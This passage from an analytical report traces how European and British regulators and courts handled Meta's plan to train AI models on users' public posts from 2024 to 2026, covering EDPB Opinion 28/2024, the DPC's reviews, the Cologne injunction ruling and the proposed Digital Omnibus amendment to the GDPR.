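That account does not fully explain the timing. Meta had named its legal basis in March, and it could have fixed a faulty form without reopening that question. Yet the DPC asked for the pause so it and the other authorities could examine the legal basis. In the days before the request, noyb filed its complaints and the Norwegian and Hamburg authorities issued their public warnings.

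Other authorities' later descriptions fit either version. The Polish Personal Data Protection Office's *Meta suspends using users' data to train artificial intelligence* credits the suspension to the DPC's talks with Meta. The office's president, Mirosław Wróblewski, insisted that the authorities, including Ireland's, had to harmonise their actions. The Icelandic public information site Ísland.is attributes the postponement to Irish comments about the legal basis and a lack of transparency.

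Both explanations are probably partly true. The broken form gave the DPC good grounds for a short delay, but doubts elsewhere in Europe better explain why it asked for an open-ended one. This is an inference from the dates. The DPC's request, any minutes of the 13 June meeting and the messages the authorities exchanged that month are not known to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the DPC would have acted if noyb had not complained, or whether it warned Meta what would happen if the company refused.

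## What changed before training began

Meta restarted its plan in the United Kingdom three months after the pause and in the EU/EEA after almost a year. Both times it relied on the same legal basis, used the same public content and still let users opt out. Most of the changes were to how it told users about the plan, how they could object, and how it treated the data before and after training.

### The British restart

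On 13 September 2024 Meta announced that it would begin training on British adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions "over the coming months". Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) described few changes from June. After feedback from the ICO, Meta had made the objection form simpler, more prominent and easier to find. Users would receive in-app notifications from the following week. Meta would honour the objections it had already received and would not contact those users again.

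In a statement the same day, the ICO (2024) confirmed that the form was simpler and added that users would have longer to object. Neither organisation gave a start date for training, so it is hard to tell how much longer.

Meta and the ICO also described the ICO's role differently. Meta welcomed "the ICO's guidance supporting Meta's implementation" of legitimate interests. Stephen Almond of the ICO said the regulator "has not provided regulatory approval" and that Meta had to ensure and demonstrate its own compliance. Both statements can be true, because a regulator can advise that a legal basis is available for this kind of training without finding that a particular company meets its conditions. In its post, Meta claimed only that legitimate interests "can be a valid legal basis" for certain data, but a user who read the post alone could easily have thought the ICO had cleared the plan.

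Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, recounted in *ICO fails UK Meta users* that it had asked the ICO to investigate and to order Meta to stop training without opt-in consent. The ICO (2024) replied on 25 September, repeating that it had approved nothing. The ICO is not known to have issued an order.

### What the EDPB said in December 2024

In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion, hoping to get one answer for the whole of Europe. It asked when an AI model counts as anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interests to develop and use a model, and what the consequences are if the company trained the model unlawfully. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

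The board accepted that a company can use **legitimate interests** as a basis for AI models. It ranked none of the GDPR's six legal bases above the others, so a company does not have to try consent first. This contradicted noyb's view that only an opt-in would do. But a company must still pass the three-step test for its own model and produce the evidence, so the board's position did not settle the matter for Meta.

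The question of **anonymity** matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The board set two conditions, both of which a model must meet:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood that the model would produce such data in answer to a query, whether or not the user was trying to get it, must be insignificant too.

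The regulator has to consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The test is therefore harder to pass for a model like Llama, whose parameters outsiders can download and examine, than for one the public can use only through a chat window.

As evidence, the board suggested records of how the company selected and cleaned its data, and results of simulated attacks. In these attacks, a tester might try to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, or to make the model repeat its training text.

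The answer on **unlawful training** depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data:

- If the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the regulator must judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. Where the later use relies on legitimate interests, the breach counts against the company in the balancing test.
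- If a different company runs such a model, it must first make an appropriate check that the developer did not break the law. This could affect any European business that builds a product on Llama.
- If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach does not affect that use.

Regulators can still act against the breach itself by fining the company or ordering it to delete the data it used unlawfully. If lesser measures are not enough, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model. Such an order is the most powerful remedy the board described for someone whose post Meta cannot remove from a trained model, though a regulator would have to show that it was proportionate.

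The opinion did not decide the Meta case, partly because the DPC had requested it under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets an authority ask the board about a matter of general application. The board therefore set out criteria for regulators to apply, and did not examine Meta's documents or rule on its plan. It also put aside several subjects, including special category data and whether a company may reuse data it collected for a different purpose. Both were central to Meta's plan to train on years of old posts.

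When Meta announced its European restart in April 2025, it said the board had confirmed that Meta's original approach met its legal obligations. The board's opinion supports only the much narrower claim that Meta's choice of legal basis was not ruled out from the start.

### The 2024 and 2025 plans compared

Meta sent the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) new documents in February 2025. The DPC reviewed them, collected comments from the other EU/EEA authorities and made recommendations. On 21 May it published a list of what Meta had changed. Training was to begin on 27 May, 347 days after the pause.

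| | Plan of June 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions | The same, plus users' interactions with Meta's AI features |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Users who do nothing | Included | Included |
| Notices | In-app notifications and emails | Updated notices, again sent to all users |
| Objection form | Asked for reasons and failed for some users, especially in the mobile app | Easier to use, and working in the app and throughout Europe |
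| Notice period | 35 days at most | About six weeks from the April announcement |
| Making posts private | Possible | Possible, with instructions for changing all posts |
| De-identification | Not in Meta's public account | Updated |
| Filters | Not in Meta's public account | Updated filters for training data and for the model's output |
| Risk assessments | Unpublished | Updated, still unpublished |

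The first row shows one way the plan had grown. In June 2024, Meta said it expected to use people's interactions with its AI features later. By May 2025, the plan included these interactions, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025), which quoted Meta's privacy pages.

The technical measures are probably the most significant improvements, but the public knows little about them. De-identification generally means removing or replacing details such as names. A filter on the training data keeps some material out of the model. An output filter blocks certain answers but does not change the model's parameters, so it would do less for someone whose data is already in a model that outsiders can download and run without the filter. The DPC did not publish error rates or test results for any of these measures. It wrote that Meta had "updated" them, so earlier versions may have existed in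 2024.

The repaired objection form and clearer notices helped users, but they count for less in the balancing test than de-identification, because the GDPR already required Meta to inform people and let them object.

The DPC also credited Meta with having "provided access to the Objection Form for over a year". That is correct if the year is counted from the first notices in May 2024, but Meta's privacy policy did not link to the form for part of that time.

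LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, went through a similar process in 2025 and, according to the Data Protection Commission (DPC), agreed to use fewer kinds of personal data from a shorter period. The DPC's list of changes for Meta includes no comparable reduction. A cut-off date would have excluded the oldest posts, whose writers had the least reason to expect them to be used for training AI.

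### The challenges of May 2025

Some regulators were less reassured than the DPC. *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities had told users in April to object if they did not want Meta to use their public data. After the DPC's statement, the Hamburg authority sent Meta a "hearing letter", a formal invitation to comment before a regulator takes action. *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* raised the possibility that German officials would try to overrule the DPC. They did not, and on 27 May the Hamburg authority announced that it would not use the urgency procedure.

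Consumer and privacy groups also tried to stop the training. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May. Two days later noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, with a European class action as a possible next step.

The Norwegian Consumer Council wrote to Meta on 22 May, repeating noyb's argument from the advertising judgment and complaining that Meta had still not published its balancing test. The complaint was fair, because without the test users could not see why Meta thought its interests outweighed theirs, and outsiders could not check the reasoning.

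The Norwegian Consumer Council also argued that Meta could not make 27 May a deadline, because Article 21 lets people object "at any time". The legal right to object continues after training starts, but a later objection could not undo training Meta had already done. The council complained that people without accounts still had no way to opt out.

The letter was less convincing on *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on search engines. The council cited it to argue that commercial interests cannot justify collecting data from public websites, even to index them. But the court did not forbid indexing. It held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a serious interference with a person's rights, and it allowed people to have certain results about them removed.

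The council also made two arguments outside the GDPR. It said WhatsApp users had received contradictory information about whether Meta would train on their conversations with its assistant, which could be misleading under consumer law. It also suspected a breach of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits when the largest platforms can combine personal data from different services without consent.

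The Cologne court refused the injunction on 23 May, 11 days after the application. On a provisional view, it found no breach of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. Its main reasons were these:

- Training AI was a legitimate purpose, and Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it. The court accepted that training needs large amounts of data, which nobody can anonymise completely and reliably.
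- Meta would use only public content, which search engines could also find, and would leave out direct identifiers such as users' names and postal addresses.
- Users had known of the plan since 2024 and could object or make their posts private.
- The Digital Markets Act did not stand in the way because Meta would not link one person's data across its services.

The court acknowledged that the dataset might include sensitive data and information about children and other third parties, but did not think this changed the outcome of the balancing test. The court was generous to Meta on necessity, since it had no time to check with technical experts whether training needs every available post.

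Because these were interim proceedings, the court made only a summary assessment. It could not consult the European Commission on the Digital Markets Act as the law envisages, and it noted the lack of case law. Its decision does not bind the DPC or courts in other countries, and the consumer association remained free to bring a full case. The judges also took the DPC's inaction as support for their decision, but this is weak support because the DPC has never found the training lawful.

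In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig, Germany, rejected another application, this one from the Dutch foundation SOMI. It held that SOMI had waited too long for the matter to be urgent, so it did not need to decide whether the training was legal. Neither court, nor the Court of Justice, is known to have issued a full judgment on Meta's training.

### What the DPC has said since

In its statement of 21 May 2025, the DPC welcomed "significant measures and improvements" but did not say that Meta complied with the GDPR. Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025) wrongly reported the statement as an approval. The DPC expressly denied any approval in its later annual report.

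In the same report, the DPC denied having approved LinkedIn's training but said LinkedIn's changes had addressed its concerns well enough that it saw no need for further intervention "at present". The DPC's passage on Meta contains no such assurance, though this may be only a difference in drafting.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well its safeguards work. In May 2025, the DPC expected that report in October, but in its annual report, published in June 2026, it wrote that Meta would submit the report after completing a training run with EU/EEA data. This suggests that Meta had not yet told the DPC of a completed run. The DPC is not known to have announced since then that it has received Meta's report.

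A sensible reason for the delay is that nobody can fully test a model's safeguards before the model exists. But the new deadline depends on Meta's own schedule, whereas LinkedIn had to report within five months of starting. If the report shows that a filter failed, the posts will already have influenced the model.

In April 2026 a DPC commissioner said the regulator can review whether companies are applying the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). The DPC has not published such a review of Meta.

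The DPC published its account of this kind of work on 25 September. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies, including Meta, over about 180 AI products and services, according to *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). Most of these cases ended in recommendations. The full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes the DPC's supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The DPC uses it to try to change products before they reach the market.

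Transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The DPC also told companies that explaining their use of data afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. Meta's two rounds of notices fit that advice. Under this arrangement, however, users see the DPC's recommendations only if it chooses to describe them, and they get no decision they can challenge.

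On 4 December 2026 the DPC took a stricter position on private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that AI agents would extract from people's email or direct messages. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The DPC (2026) said that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR" and that the companies had committed not to do it. Several had also committed not to train on special category data, but talks on that subject were continuing.

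The DPC did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them. Meta had excluded private messages with friends and family from its plan since 2024. The DPC declared one kind of training unlawful without a formal inquiry, but it has avoided saying whether training on public posts is lawful.

### The proposal to change the GDPR

The EU's legislators may settle part of that question. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

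Their version has a new Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that it would essentially allow companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on that basis, but its validity is disputed. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep their right to object.

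In *AI* (2026), noyb called the clause a "digital expropriation" and argued that it would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. It also correctly pointed out that the safeguards the member states mention, including the right to object, already apply under existing law. It is less certain that the clause would give companies automatic permission, because it refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. If regulators still had to weigh each case, the clause would confirm what the EDPB accepted in 2024, but if they had to presume that the company's interest prevails, it would remove the step where Meta's plan was most vulnerable.

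Rudl reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. Germany's known objections were to the rules on cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment. Its vote was not against AI training, since noyb lists it among the clause's supporters.

The clause is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far from agreement in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament, the member states and the Commission must then agree on a final text. Until an amendment takes effect, Meta's training remains subject to the three-step test that applied in June 2024.
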